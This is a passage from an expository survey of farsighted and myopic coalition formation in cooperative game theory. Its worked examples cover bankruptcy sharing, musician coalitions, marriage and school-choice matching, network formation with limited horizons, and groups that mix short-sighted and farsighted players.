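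This rule doesn't limit how the new division treats outsiders, so the coalition in effect chooses their payoffs too. That doesn't matter in the core, where the deviating players care only about their own payoffs and no further moves follow. But in a chain of moves, what outsiders receive determines who wants to move next.

Béal and colleagues use a bankruptcy to show what players can do with this freedom. A firm has 7 left and owes its four creditors 13, 9, 21 and 4. A group of creditors is worth whatever remains after paying everyone else in full. All four creditors together are worth 7, the first three are worth 7 − 4 = 3, and every other group is worth nothing.

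Suppose the starting point is the Shapley value, which gives each player their average contribution over all the orders in which the group could assemble. Creditor 4 contributes 4 when joining last, which happens in a quarter of the orders, and nothing otherwise. So creditor 4 gets 1 and the others get 2 each. The following chain leaves creditor 4 much better off.

| Who moves | New division (creditors 1, 2, 3, 4) | Movers' payoffs before the move and at the end |
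|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2, 2, 2, 1 | |
| Creditor 4 | 0, 0, 7, 0 | 1 and 4 |
| Creditors 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 0, 7 | 0 and 1 each |
| Creditors 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 0 and 1 each |

Creditor 4 gives everything to creditor 3, which provokes creditors 1 and 2 into taking it away again. The first three creditors then have nothing. Together they can secure at most 3, which leaves 4 for creditor 4.

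Béal and colleagues proved that, with moves of this kind, every game with transferable utility has a farsighted stable set. If no coalition short of the grand coalition earns more than its members could earn alone, the only such set contains every division. Otherwise there are infinitely many farsighted stable sets, each consisting of a single division. When players earn nothing alone, a division u forms such a set exactly if some coalition S, short of the grand coalition, satisfies

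uᵢ > 0 for every i in S, and Σᵢ∈S uᵢ ≤ v(S).

In the bankruptcy, S can only be the first three creditors, so creditor 4 gets at least 4 in every stable division. Creditor 4 gets at most 4 in the core.

The theorem is impressive, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's original stable sets do not always exist, but it has strange consequences. The musicians earn 60 as any duo and 120 as a trio. Under the formula, a division of 30, 30 and 60 is stable, and so is one of 1, 1 and 118, because in each case some duo gets no more than the 60 it could earn by itself. The equal split of 40 each is not stable under the formula, although it is in the core.

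Ray and Vohra, in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, blame the power of those who move to set outsiders' payoffs. Creditor 4's opening move exceeds any sensible limit on that power, since it gives 7 to creditor 3 although the other three creditors together are worth only 3 without creditor 4. Their survey has a simpler example. Suppose three musicians, Ann, Bo and Cy, earn 2 as any duo and 6 as a trio, and a fourth, Dee, adds nothing to any group. If the trio starts with 2 each and Dee with nothing, Dee can assign all 6 to Ann. Bo then assigns all 6 to Dee, and finally Ann and Bo take 1 each, which leaves Dee with 4.

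They fix this by recording the coalition structure along with the payoffs. A new coalition can divide only its own worth among its members. Coalitions that lose no members to it keep what they had, and the players it leaves behind can share only what their own groups earn. Ray and Vohra call this principle coalitional sovereignty. Under it, Dee can leave the group but cannot give Ann the other musicians' money.

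Under the corrected definition, the musicians' equal split forms a farsighted stable set by itself. The division of 1, 1 and 118 no longer does, because a single division can form such a set only if it is in the core. The guarantee that a stable set exists is weaker, however. Ray and Vohra conjectured in 2013 that every game with transferable utility has a farsighted stable set under this definition, but they did not prove it. The published version, *The Farsighted Stable Set* (2015), adds a thorough study of simple games, in which a coalition either wins or gets nothing. Its results suggest that stable sets with one division and stable sets with several do not occur in the same game.

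### One process for moves and offers

Ray and Vohra's survey goes further and combines the moves of coalitions and the offers of individual bargainers in a single model. In each period the game is in some state, which records at least which players are in which coalitions and what each player earns. A fixed rule, possibly random, selects an active coalition and the partners it may approach. The coalition can keep the current state or propose a new one, and every partner it approaches must agree to the change. Players receive a payoff in every period, with later payoffs discounted by a factor δ per period.

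In equilibrium, everyone involved in a move must do at least as well as if they had blocked it, counting all later payoffs. The active coalition must also have no other acceptable move that all its members would prefer. If coalitions never need partners, the model describes groups that walk out, as in the arrow diagrams. If the active coalition is always a single person who needs the consent of others, it describes bargaining.

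Because the rule determines who moves, players can predict each other's moves even where the earlier solutions fail. Suppose player 1 can move from *a*, where all three players get 1, to *b*, where they all get 0. Players 2 and 3 can then move together to *c*, which pays the three players 10, 5 and 5, or to *d*, which pays 0, 1 and 1. From *d*, player 2 can move to an outcome that pays 0, 20 and 10, and player 3 can move to one that pays 0, 10 and 20.

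Xue's solution tests whole paths instead of single outcomes, and it handles both variants of his two-player example correctly. In this game, it gives no stable path from *d*, because players 2 and 3 each want to move before the other. Without a prediction for *d*, it cannot use *d* to rule out the path to *c*, so it allows player 1 to move to *b* in the hope of getting 10. But players 2 and 3 both do better through *d*, whoever moves first. If the rule gives them equal chances of moving first, each expects 15, compared with 5 in *c*. They therefore choose *d*, so player 1 does best to stay in *a*.

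The drawback is that the analyst must know or assume the rule, and *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* warns that predictions from games with a set order of moves are quite sensitive to the exact process. Ray and Vohra answer that in several simpler types of games, their model gives the same stable outcomes under every rule in a broad class.

The political game of Acemoglu and colleagues is one of these, provided that players are patient enough. In the 20-35-45 game played period by period, a player 20 who joins 35 gets 36.4% of the prize for one period and nothing afterwards. By staying in the grand coalition, it gets 20% in every period, worth 20%/(1 − δ) in total. Joining pays if

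36.4% > 20% / (1 − δ), or δ < 0.45.

Even a player 20 who perfectly foresees being excluded will therefore join the pair if a payoff next period is worth less than 45% of the same payoff today. An experimenter can remove this reason for joining by paying everyone only once, at the end of the game.

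## Players who look a few moves ahead, and groups that mix short and long foresight

A player 20 who joins a doomed pair may care little about the next period, or may never have thought about it. Another player might look only two or three moves ahead, and a group can include all these kinds of players. Game theorists have separate models for impatience, limited foresight and mixed groups.

### Looking k moves ahead

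A horizon of two is enough in the 20-35-45 game, but other games need a longer one. For the three villages, the first two roads bring only costs, and the villages benefit when they build the third.

Herings and colleagues analyse a version of this game using farsighted paths of limited length. Each move adds or cuts one link, and whoever makes it compares the network they are leaving with the one at the end of the path. When two players add a link, neither may lose by the end and at least one must gain. Players with a horizon of K can follow paths of up to K moves. A set of networks is then stable at horizon K if it meets three conditions:

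1. Any move out of the set carries a threat. It could lead, within the horizon, to a network where someone who cut a link has gained nothing, or where two players who added one find that either of them is worse off or neither has gained.
2. From every network outside the set, some series of paths, each of at most K moves, leads into it.
3. No smaller set meets both of the other conditions.

When players look K moves ahead, a threat fewer than K moves away counts only if it belongs to the stable set, because players can see whether the game would move on from there. A threat exactly K moves away always counts, because players cannot see what would follow. With K = 1, the definition gives the myopic stable set.

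| Horizon | Starting with no roads | Starting with one road | Stable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody builds | A village cuts the road | No roads, and all three roads |
| 2 | Nobody builds | Villages can build the other two, or cut the road | No roads, and all three roads |
| 3 or more | Villages build all three | Villages can build the other two, or cut the road | All three roads |

Looking two moves ahead helps only if a road already exists. In the general version, where the benefit grows with the number of villages, ten villages would need to look 45 moves ahead, one for each road.

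A much shorter horizon is enough if players can stop and plan again along the way. In a model of criminal networks, bigger gangs are more likely to win the loot, which goes to the members with the most links. With three criminals, an unlinked criminal expects 1, and each member of a linked pair expects 2. If one criminal links to both of the others, that criminal gets 9 and the others get nothing. If all three link to each other, each gets 3. A short-sighted outsider refuses to join a pair, because joining would cut their payoff from 1 to 0. An outsider who looks two moves ahead joins, because the next link will give each criminal 3.

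Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch found in *Horizon-K Farsightedness in Criminal Networks* that when n criminals look n − 1 moves ahead, the complete network is the only stable prediction. For ten criminals, looking nine moves ahead is therefore enough, although the complete network has 45 links. They don't need to foresee every step from the start because each plan adds links that leave the planners better off.

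Atay, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2022), in *Limited Farsightedness in Priority-Based Matching*, instead define a path on which each person who moves compares their present position with the one k moves later, or with the end of the path if that comes sooner. The path can be longer than k moves, so the horizon shifts forward with each move. Their stable set is defined like the farsighted stable set, but with these paths in place of paths with unlimited foresight.

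Both versions assume that players know enough about each other's payoffs to tell which moves others would accept within the horizon. Neither requires players to judge how far ahead others can see. The basic definitions give everyone the same horizon, although Herings and colleagues also discuss criminals with different horizons.

### When a longer horizon does not help

An extra move of foresight does not always bring players closer to the full-foresight outcome, as a three-player example by Herings and colleagues shows.

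| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1–3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–3 and 2–3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network with only the link 1–2, which gives every player a payoff of 4, may not last, because player 1 could get 5 by cutting the link. But the other two players would then link to each other, which would reduce player 1's payoff to 1.

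- With a horizon of one, player 1 sees only the 5 and cuts the link. The network 2–3 is the only stable outcome.
- With a horizon of two, player 1 also sees players 2 and 3 linking up, and keeps the link. The network 1–2 is now a stable set by itself.
- With a horizon of three, player 1 can see that the network 2–3 would not last if 1–2 were the only stable outcome. The threat no longer counts, and nothing else within the horizon replaces it. Player 1 cuts the link, so 1–2 is no longer a stable set by itself.
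- With a horizon of four or more, player 1 sees the whole circuit. After the cut, players 2 and 3 link, players 1 and 2 link again, and player 2 drops player 3. Everyone is back at 4, so player 1 has gained nothing by cutting, and 1–2 is stable again.

Players with a horizon of two therefore agree with fully farsighted players about the network 1–2, but players with a horizon of three do not. This reversal depends on the rule about which threats count, so an analyst who doubts that rule should not rely on the reversal. The network 2–3 is a stable set at every horizon, so the theory does not predict which of the two networks will form.

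Research partnerships give a case where the short-sighted outcome survives at every horizon. In the model of Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2022), in *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation*, firms that are linked, directly or through others, share knowledge that lowers their costs, and all the firms then compete in one market. With eight firms, the payoffs include these:

| Group sizes | Payoff to each firm, in the same order |
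|---|---|
| 8 | 50 |
| 6 and 2 | 56, 20 |
| 5, 2 and 1 | 57, 30, 21 |
| 5 and 3 | 53, 35 |
| 4, 3 and 1 | 52, 43, 25 |

Starting from groups of six and two, five members of the larger group gain by excluding the sixth, going from 56 to 57. The excluded firm then joins the pair, which brings the five down to 53. They don't exclude another member, since that would bring them down to 52. Short-sighted firms therefore end up in groups of five and three, while full foresight predicts six and two.

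Mauleon and colleagues proved that any network with groups of five and three and no superfluous links is a stable set by itself at every horizon of two or more. A network with groups of six and two fails the condition on threats when foresight is limited. The short-sighted outcome survives partly because firms in the horizon model can finish one plan and then make another they had not foreseen, whereas the full-foresight solution requires a single plan that leads all the way.

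Players who look only a few moves ahead sometimes reach the same outcome as players who look further. In *Limited Farsightedness in the Housing Matching Model* (2025), where people trade houses, every horizon of three or more moves gives the same stable allocation.

### Some players short-sighted, others farsighted

Experiments on forming links suggest that people in the same group differ in foresight. This led Luo, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2020) to study mixed groups in *Network formation with myopic and farsighted players*. Along a mixed improving path, a short-sighted player compares the present outcome with the next one, and a farsighted player compares it with the final one. The stable set is defined like the farsighted stable set, but with mixed paths.

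Short-sighted players act as though everyone were short-sighted, while farsighted players know exactly who can see ahead, and they can use this knowledge.

*Do Stable Outcomes Survive in Marriage Problems with Myopic and Farsighted Players?* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2020) gives an example with three farsighted women and three short-sighted men. The names below are added for convenience.

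| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Rosa | Sara | Tina |
| Ned | Tina | Rosa | Sara |
| Oli | Rosa | Sara | Tina |
| Rosa | Ned | Max | Oli |
| Sara | Max | Ned | Oli |
| Tina | Max | Ned | Oli |

Everybody would rather marry anyone on the list than stay single. The only matching in the core pairs Max with Rosa, Ned with Tina, and Oli with Sara. The six people would settle on this matching if they were all short-sighted or all farsighted.

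In the mixed group, Rosa and Tina can do better. Rosa leaves Max and Tina leaves Ned. Both men are now single, and since they consider only the next step, each accepts any woman willing to marry him. Ned marries Rosa and Max marries Tina, so both women get their first choice. If the men had foresight too, they could undo this by leaving their new wives and waiting for the old ones to take them back.

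The new matching is outside the core, because Max and Sara prefer each other to their partners. But Sara can foresee that her gain from marrying Max would be temporary. Tina, left single, would take Ned from Rosa, Rosa would then take Max from Sara, and Sara would be back with Oli. Herings and colleagues show that the new matching is the only stable set in this mixed group.

They also found that if all the women are farsighted and all the men short-sighted, the core fails as a prediction whenever some other matching is acceptable to everyone and makes at least one woman better off, and no woman worse off, than the women's best core matching. This result assumes that both members of a new couple must gain. If it is enough for one to gain and the other not to lose, the core matching and the new matching in the example are each a stable set.

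Mixing short and long foresight does not always favour the farsighted. In a four-player example from Luo and colleagues, each player gets 8 with no links and 9 with all six possible links. When the players form a line, the two in the middle get 8 and the two at the ends get 5. If one middle player cuts the link to the neighbour at the end, the players at the ends of the remaining line of three get 9 and the one in the middle gets −2. In every other network, each player loses 1 for each of their links.

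A short-sighted middle player would cut a link to get 9, and the players would soon cut the remaining links too. Four farsighted players would accept temporary losses and build the complete network. But if the middle players are farsighted and the end players short-sighted, the line can last. The end players refuse to accept losses on the way to the complete network, and the middle players foresee that cutting a link would end with no links, which would give them the same 8 they already have. All four therefore get less than the 9 they could each have.

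In another of their models, mixing short-sighted and farsighted players can lead to a better network. When links are moderately costly, the network with the highest total payoff is a star, in which one central player is linked to all the others. The central player does worse than the others, so farsighted players avoid that position. If there are enough farsighted players, they can steer a short-sighted player into the centre, and a star with a short-sighted centre is the only stable outcome. When everybody is farsighted, they may end up in a less productive network, such as a circle of four players. If the central player later becomes farsighted, the star breaks up and another forms around somebody who is still short-sighted.

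### Seeing everything but caring little about later

Luo and colleagues remark that the difference between short-sighted and farsighted players may be patience, with a discount factor δ near 0 for the short-sighted and near 1 for the farsighted.

The juntas of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin make this precise. Consider a member with power w in a ruling group with total power W. Others invite this member into a smaller group with total power W′, which will exclude the member one period later. If the alternative is to stay in the larger group for good, accepting pays when

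w/W′ > (w/W) / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ < (W − W′)/W.

The right-hand side is the share of power held by the people the smaller group would remove. Player 20's threshold is therefore 0.45 if player 35 invites them and 0.35 if player 45 does. Player 35's threshold is 0.20 if player 45 invites them. Impatient players are most willing to remove the most powerful rival, because doing so frees the largest share of the prize.

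In the junta with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, patient and impatient members alike begin by removing the strongest, but patience determines what happens next. Among the remaining three, the member with power 3 holds 25% of the prize. This member could get 42.9% for one period and nothing afterwards by joining the member with power 4 against the member with power 5, but would gain from doing so only if δ is below 5/12, or about 0.42. With δ = 0.9, the three stay together, as Acemoglu and colleagues' rule for self-enforcing coalitions predicts. With δ = 0.3, the two weakest remove the third, and the member with power 4 then takes everything. Short-sighted players in an arrow diagram would make the same moves, but here the member with power 3 knows that its own removal will follow.

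The discounting model assumes the most about what players know. They must know the rule that decides who moves next, how much others value each outcome and how patient others are, because all of this affects what the others will do.

### Choosing a model

An analyst can often tell a short horizon from impatience by paying people only at the end. If player 20 still joins 35, that player either has not looked far enough ahead or has misjudged 35. The analyst can also vary the number of moves and the delay separately. A player with a short horizon should respond to extra moves before the exclusion, even if they all happen within a minute, while an impatient player should respond to a longer wait, even if there is only one move.

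The mixed model suits groups in which the analyst has an independent reason to think that certain people see further, such as experienced negotiators facing newcomers. The outcome depends on who is farsighted as well as how many people are. In the marriage example, giving foresight to the men instead of the women would leave the core matching as the only stable outcome. Max and Ned already have their first choices in that matching, and the only woman who would leave Oli better off is Rosa, who is with Max. If the analyst does not know who is farsighted, it makes sense to compute the outcome for several assignments of foresight and rely only on what the outcomes have in common.

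A fixed horizon is the easiest model to apply when the order of moves is unclear and the players seem much alike. The analyst can start with a horizon of one and raise it until the prediction changes, but should then test longer horizons too, because in the three-player network the prediction at a horizon of two disappeared at three and returned at four.

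## Conditions under which short-sighted and full reasoning lead to the same coalitions

In some games, an analyst can show in advance that how far ahead players look makes no difference, which saves the time of testing each horizon. Most of the relevant theorems show that a certain outcome is stable both for short-sighted players and for players with full foresight. Fewer show that both kinds of player will reach that outcome from any starting point, which a prediction requires. In the games below, coalitions have no effects on outsiders, because such effects are a separate cause of disagreement between short-sighted and full reasoning.

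### Games in which immediate gains lead to the core

No short-sighted group leaves a core outcome, but short-sighted players may never arrive at one, as in the circular game with Ann, Bo and Cy when the trio pays each musician between 1 and 2. The analyst should therefore check whether some chain of immediate gains leads from every outcome to the core. Demuynck and colleagues call this the weak improvement property. They prove that the myopic stable set equals the core exactly when a game has it. (In infinite games the chains need only come arbitrarily close to the core, and the theorem requires a mild continuity condition.)

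In a finite game, the myopic stable set equals the core exactly when every outcome outside the core has a chain into it. No chain leads out of a core outcome, so every myopic stable set must contain the whole core. If every other outcome has a chain into the core, the core meets the conditions for a myopic stable set, and no smaller set can. Conversely, if the myopic stable set equals the core, these chains exist by external stability.

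Theorists have checked several families of games, including those in which members can split a coalition's worth as they like. The coalition structure core of such a game consists of the outcomes in which the members of every possible coalition already receive, in total, at least what that coalition could earn. Demuynck and colleagues show that whenever this core is non-empty, the myopic stable set equals it. They build on a 2013 result by Béal, Rémila and Solal, who found that n players can reach the core from any outcome in at most (n² + 4n)/4 moves, which is five moves for three players and 35 for ten. Some movers in those sequences only break even. Demuynck and colleagues have the movers who gain give a tiny amount to the others, so that every mover gains and the sequence ends as close to the core as one likes.

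Letting the musicians divide the money freely can end the cycling in the circular game. Suppose a duo earns 3 and the trio earns 4.8. With fixed shares of 1.6 each, the trio never forms from a duo. Suppose instead that the musicians can bargain, and that Ann and Bo start as a duo in which Ann gets 2 and Bo gets 1. Bo leaves to play with Cy, and they take 1.6 and 1.4. All three then form a trio that pays Ann 1.7, Bo 1.65 and Cy 1.45. Each move immediately raised the earnings of everyone who made it. Every pair in the trio now receives at least 3.1, so no duo wants to leave.

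In the marriage model, Roth and Vande Vate proved in 1990 that a sequence of moves, each of which immediately benefits the people making it, leads from any matching to a stable one. Their proof starts with a small group in which no two people would both rather be together than stay as they are, and adds one person at a time. If the newcomer is a woman, she pairs with the man she likes best among those who would have her. Any woman he leaves then does the same. Each switch makes a man in the group better off and none worse off, so the switching eventually stops and the next person can join. The myopic stable set is therefore the set of stable matchings.

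That argument requires abandoned partners to become single. In Donald Knuth's version of the model, everyone must be married, and when a new couple forms, the two deserted partners must marry each other. Tamura showed in 1993 that in this version, with four or more women, there are preferences and starting matchings from which couples who pair up for immediate gain never reach a stable matching.

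Nash equilibria pass the check in two further families, in which players change their own choices one at a time. A pseudo-potential game has a function P of everybody's choices with the following property: if one of a player's options makes P largest, given the others' choices, that option is a best reply. Suppose three musicians each pick one of two venues, and those at the same venue split its takings of 6 equally. P is the sum over both venues of 6/1 + 6/2 + … + 6/n, where n is the number of musicians at the venue. A musician who switches changes P by exactly their own gain. With all three at one venue, P is 11. When one leaves, P rises to 15 and nobody can gain by switching.

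In the general proof, the player who can raise P the most moves next. P never falls, and play can settle only where nobody can raise it, which is a Nash equilibrium. The other family is finite supermodular games, in which a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. In both families the myopic stable set is the set of pure Nash equilibria, in which nobody randomizes.

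### Core outcomes under full foresight

A player with full foresight might leave a core outcome because of what would happen afterwards. *Farsighted stability in hedonic games* (Diamantoudi and Xue, 2003) shows that when players care only about who is in their own coalition and are never indifferent between two coalitions, every core structure is also farsighted stable. Every Nash stable structure is too, but not every individually stable one.

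A core structure p is a farsighted stable set by itself, because a farsighted path leads to p from every other structure q. Every coalition in q that is not part of p has at least one member who prefers p, since otherwise its members would all gain by leaving p to form it. In the first step of the path, those members leave, and their former partners end up alone. In the second step, the coalitions of p form. Everyone involved is willing to join because they are now alone, and nobody in a core structure would rather be alone.

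For example, if each member of the trio gets 1.5, Bo can leave Ann because he expects to end up in the trio and get that instead of 1. Ann is then alone and agrees to join. A short-sighted Bo also leaves Ann, but to join Cy.

If every group of players also has a top coalition, short-sighted and full reasoning lead to the same coalitions. According to *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents*, Diamantoudi and Xue proved that the top-coalition structure is then the only outcome in Chwe's largest consistent set and forms the only farsighted stable set. Members of a top coalition can't hope for anything better, however far ahead they look, and short-sighted players can also reach this structure from any starting point.

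Mauleon, Vannetelbosch and Vergote (2011), in *von Neumann-Morgenstern farsightedly stable sets in two-sided matching*, found that a set of matchings in a marriage problem is farsightedly stable exactly when it consists of one stable matching. The largest consistent set can also contain unstable matchings.

Matching is harder when couples look for jobs together, because each partner's job affects what the other will accept. In *Matching markets with farsighted couples*, Atay, Funck and colleagues (2023) proved that a single matching is a farsighted stable set if and only if it is stable. If a matching is unstable, some couple and some hospitals would rather be matched with each other. Once they are, they will never separate to reach the unstable matching, so no farsighted path leads back to it. If the matching is stable, a path like the one above leads to it from every other matching.

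An example from Klaus and Klijn shows how much short-sighted players and players who reason fully can still differ. Three hospitals have one post each. Hospital 1 prefers Eve to Dan, hospital 2 ranks Eve, Fay and Dan in that order, and hospital 3 ranks Eve, Gus and Dan. Dan and Eve are a couple. They rank Dan at 3 and Eve at 1 first, Dan at 2 and Eve at 3 second, and Dan at 1 and Eve at 2 third. Fay and Gus accept only Fay at 2 and Gus at 3. If one partner loses a post, the other resigns.

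| Posts now | Who moves | Posts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dan at 3, Eve at 1 | Hospitals 2 and 3 hire Fay and Gus | Fay at 2, Gus at 3 |
| Fay at 2, Gus at 3 | Hospitals 1 and 2 hire Dan and Eve | Dan at 1, Eve at 2 |
| Dan at 1, Eve at 2 | Hospitals 3 and 1 hire Dan and Eve | Dan at 3, Eve at 1 |

The only stable matching has Dan at hospital 2 and Eve at hospital 3, and the cycle never reaches it. Hospital 2 will not give up Eve or Fay for Dan, and the only time its post is vacant, Dan and Eve already have their first choice. With foresight, hospital 3 can break the cycle by dismissing Dan. He and Eve then no longer have two posts, so they accept hospitals 2 and 3, and hospital 3 gets Eve, its favourite.

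### When k steps of reasoning are enough

Level-k players choose the same strategies as equilibrium players in games that the analyst can solve by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative does better against everything the others might do. After deleting all such strategies, the analyst deletes any that have become dominated in the smaller game, and so on. If k rounds leave each player with one strategy, a level-k player plays it, whatever the level-0 rule is.

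1. A level-0 player's choice is in S₀, which contains everything.
2. Suppose every level-(j−1) choice is in Sⱼ₋₁. A level-j player then expects the others to stay within Sⱼ₋₁. Any strategy that has disappeared by round j does worse than some alternative against everything in Sⱼ₋₁, so it cannot be a best reply. The level-j choice is therefore in Sⱼ.
3. If Sₖ contains one strategy for each player, players at level k and above must choose it.

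Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy each decide in secret whether to join a recording project. Staying out pays 0. Ann earns 1 by joining, whatever the others do. Bo earns 1 by joining if Ann joins and loses 2 if she doesn't. Cy earns 1 by joining if both others join and loses 2 otherwise. The first round of eliminating dominated choices removes Ann's option of staying out, the second removes Bo's and the third removes Cy's.

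| Level (random level-0) | Ann | Bo | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins | Stays out | Stays out |
| 2 | Joins | Joins | Stays out |
| 3 and above | Joins | Joins | Joins |

A different level-0 rule could change the three refusals, but not the last row. Short-sighted players who can revise their choices reach the same outcome, because Ann joins, then Bo, then Cy, each for an immediate gain. Players with full foresight also reach it, since nobody can earn more than 1.

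The proof does not apply to the cognitive hierarchy, where players always believe that some others may be level-0. When players average τ = 1.5 steps of reasoning, Cy puts the chance that both others join at about 49%, even at the highest levels. Cy gains from joining only if that chance is above 67%, so Cy stays out at every level above 0.

In games with stages, a bad plan often does worse only if play reaches a certain point. For example, player 35's plan to keep player 20 does no harm if player 20 never joins. The argument must therefore assume that players choose their best move at every point, including those they did not expect to reach. With that assumption, one step is enough for player 35 to exclude player 20 and a second is enough for player 20 to refuse, as in the level-k calculation.

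Short-sighted and farsighted players can reach different outcomes even in a game that one round of reasoning solves, if they can keep revising their choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma every level above 0 defects, and short-sighted players end up defecting too. Bloch and van den Nouweland (2021), in *Myopic and Farsighted Stable Sets in 2-player Strategic-Form Games*, studied two-player games in which nobody is ever indifferent between outcomes. In these games, a pure Nash equilibrium forms a farsighted stable set by itself unless another outcome is better for both players, as mutual cooperation is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only such game with two choices per player in which no single outcome forms a farsighted stable set. Its farsighted stable set contains both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because a farsighted player who is cooperating expects the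 other to respond to a defection by defecting too.

### Members whom the others can exclude later

The 20-35-45 game has the weak improvement property because short-sighted players always end in its core, at 35 alone or 45 alone. But players with full foresight keep the grand coalition. The two-step argument fails here because player 35 cannot leave and take the prize without player 20's vote.

An analyst can check for this problem by asking whether accepting a gain lets others remove the player who accepted it, and whether that player could come back. An enforceable contract would remove the disagreement over the offer from the player with power 35 to the player with power 20. The disagreement also disappears if one player starts with more than half the power. With powers of 20, 25 and 55, the strongest player belongs to every majority and can exclude anyone else at any time, so that player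 ends up with the whole prize however far ahead the players reason.

### Gains that need several steps

The three villages have the opposite problem, because short-sighted players refuse a loss that would have left them better off later. An analyst can check for this problem by allowing joint moves and seeing whether the short-sighted prediction changes, as it does when the villages can plan all three roads together.

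Allowing joint moves does not always lead short-sighted and farsighted players to the same outcome. If the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can change their choices together, short-sighted players cycle. They agree to cooperate, one defects, the other defects, and they agree to cooperate again. By contrast, Bloch and van den Nouweland show that when players have full foresight, every two-player game with joint moves has a farsighted stable set with a single outcome.

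### Trading places at school

In the games above, foresight usually keeps a core outcome stable or makes other outcomes stable as well. When schools admit pupils by fixed priorities, however, foresight can replace the stable matching with a different one.

Each school ranks pupils by priority, for instance by distance from home. A school with a free seat must admit anyone on its list, and a full school must admit a pupil with higher priority in place of one with lower priority. A matching is stable if no pupil can use these rules to get into a school they prefer. Atay and colleagues, in their work on limited foresight, give an example with three pupils and three schools with one seat each.

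| Pupil | Preferences, best first | School | Priorities, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | Hill, Park, Lake | Hill | Wes, Uma, Vic |
| Vic | Hill, Lake, Park | Lake | Vic, Uma, Wes |
| Wes | Lake, Hill, Park | Park | Vic, Wes, Uma |

The only stable matching sends Wes to Hill, Vic to Lake and Uma to Park. In Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance procedure, which finds this matching, pupils apply to schools in order of preference, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority. But Wes and Vic would each prefer the other's seat.

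The top-trading-cycles procedure lets pupils trade priorities. Each pupil points to their favourite school, and each school points to the pupil with the highest priority there. Following the pointers eventually produces a loop. Here, Vic points to Hill, Hill to Wes, Wes to Lake and Lake to Vic. Everyone in a loop gets the school they point to, and the procedure starts again with the remaining pupils and seats. Vic therefore goes to Hill and Wes to Lake, and Uma goes to Park in a later round.

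This matching isn't stable when pupils are short-sighted, because Uma has priority over Vic at Hill and would take Vic's seat there. Vic would then take Lake back from Wes, Wes would take Hill back from Uma, and Uma would end up at Park again. A farsighted Uma foresees this, so she knows she would gain nothing by taking the seat.

Atay, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2022), in *School Choice with Farsighted Students*, proved that the top-trading-cycles matching is always a farsighted stable set by itself. Their proof builds a path to it from any other matching, one loop at a time:

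1. The pupils in the loop claim the seats where they have the highest priority, which nobody can refuse them.
2. They give those seats up, which leaves the seats free.
3. Each takes the seat they wanted.

Once a loop is complete, its pupils are in the best school still open to them and never move again, so the next loop can begin. Looking three steps ahead is enough if the pupils in a loop act together. If only one pupil can move at a time, the foresight needed depends on the size of the largest loop. The limited-foresight paper shows that looking 3γ − 1 moves ahead is enough when that loop has γ pupils, which is five moves for two pupils and 29 for ten.

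No farsighted path leads from the top-trading-cycles matching in the example to the deferred acceptance matching, since Vic and Wes would be worse off and Uma no better off. In a four-pupil example, the deferred acceptance matching belongs to no farsighted stable set. The result for top trading cycles also holds under the stricter rules of Dutta and Vohra and of Ray and Vohra, which require coalitions to choose their best moves.

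Diamantoudi and Xue's theorem does not apply because the schools are not players with foresight. They follow their priority lists one step at a time, as the short-sighted husbands did when their farsighted wives exchanged them. If schools were farsighted and cared about their priorities, Hill could turn Vic away and wait for Wes or Uma.

### Stable for both, but reached by only one

Even if an outcome is stable under both short-sighted and full reasoning, players of either kind may end up elsewhere. Suppose Abe prefers Lea and Ben prefers Mia, while Lea prefers Ben and Mia prefers Abe, and all four would rather marry anyone than stay single. The matching that gives both men their first choices is stable, and so is the one that gives both women theirs. Each matching also forms a farsighted stable set by itself. Short-sighted couples stay in whichever matching they start from. But if the men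 have their first choices, farsighted wives may leave, expecting the men to accept their second choices rather than stay single. The men could do the same in the other matching. Farsighted stability therefore doesn't establish that farsighted couples will stay in either matching.

The hospital example shows a different gap, because the stable matching is unique but short-sighted players can still cycle forever without reaching it. Farsighted players may not reach it either. After hospital 3 dismisses Dan, two posts are vacant, and Fay and Gus could take them before Dan and Eve do. A farsighted path shows only that there is a chain of moves by which players could hope to reach the matching. Atay, Funck and colleagues also describe a market with six hospitals and five couples that has one stable matching and a second farsighted stable set made up of three unstable matchings.

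Two further conditions close most of this gap. The first is that the core contains a single outcome, and chains of immediate gains lead to it from every other outcome. The second is that farsighted paths also lead to it from every other outcome, and none lead away from it. *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* proves that this outcome alone then forms the only farsightedly stable set. Games with strict preferences and top coalitions meet both conditions, as does the recording project when players can revise their choices, but the two marriages meet neither.

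The table shows how much agreement to expect between short-sighted and full reasoning for each feature of a game. If a game has several of these features, the row with the least agreement is the safer guide.

| Feature of the game | Short-sighted players | Players with full foresight | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preferences over one's own coalition, and every group has a top coalition | Top-coalition structure | The same structure | Complete |
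| k rounds of deletion leave one strategy each | Equilibrium, as for level k and above | Equilibrium if players choose once; possibly other outcomes if they can revise | Complete for one-off choices |
| Free division of money, non-empty core | Divisions in the core | A division that is stable by itself lies in the core | On the core, not on the division |
| Marriage | A stable matching | A stable matching | On the list of candidates, not on which one |
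| Strict preferences, non-empty core, but no top coalitions; or couples seeking jobs with a stable matching | Core outcome or endless cycle | Core outcomes, possibly others | Partial; look for cycles |
| Empty core | Endless cycle | Possibly no farsighted stable set | None to rely on |
| Members can exclude each other for good | Group keeps shrinking | Group stops while its members can still trust each other | None, unless one player can win alone |
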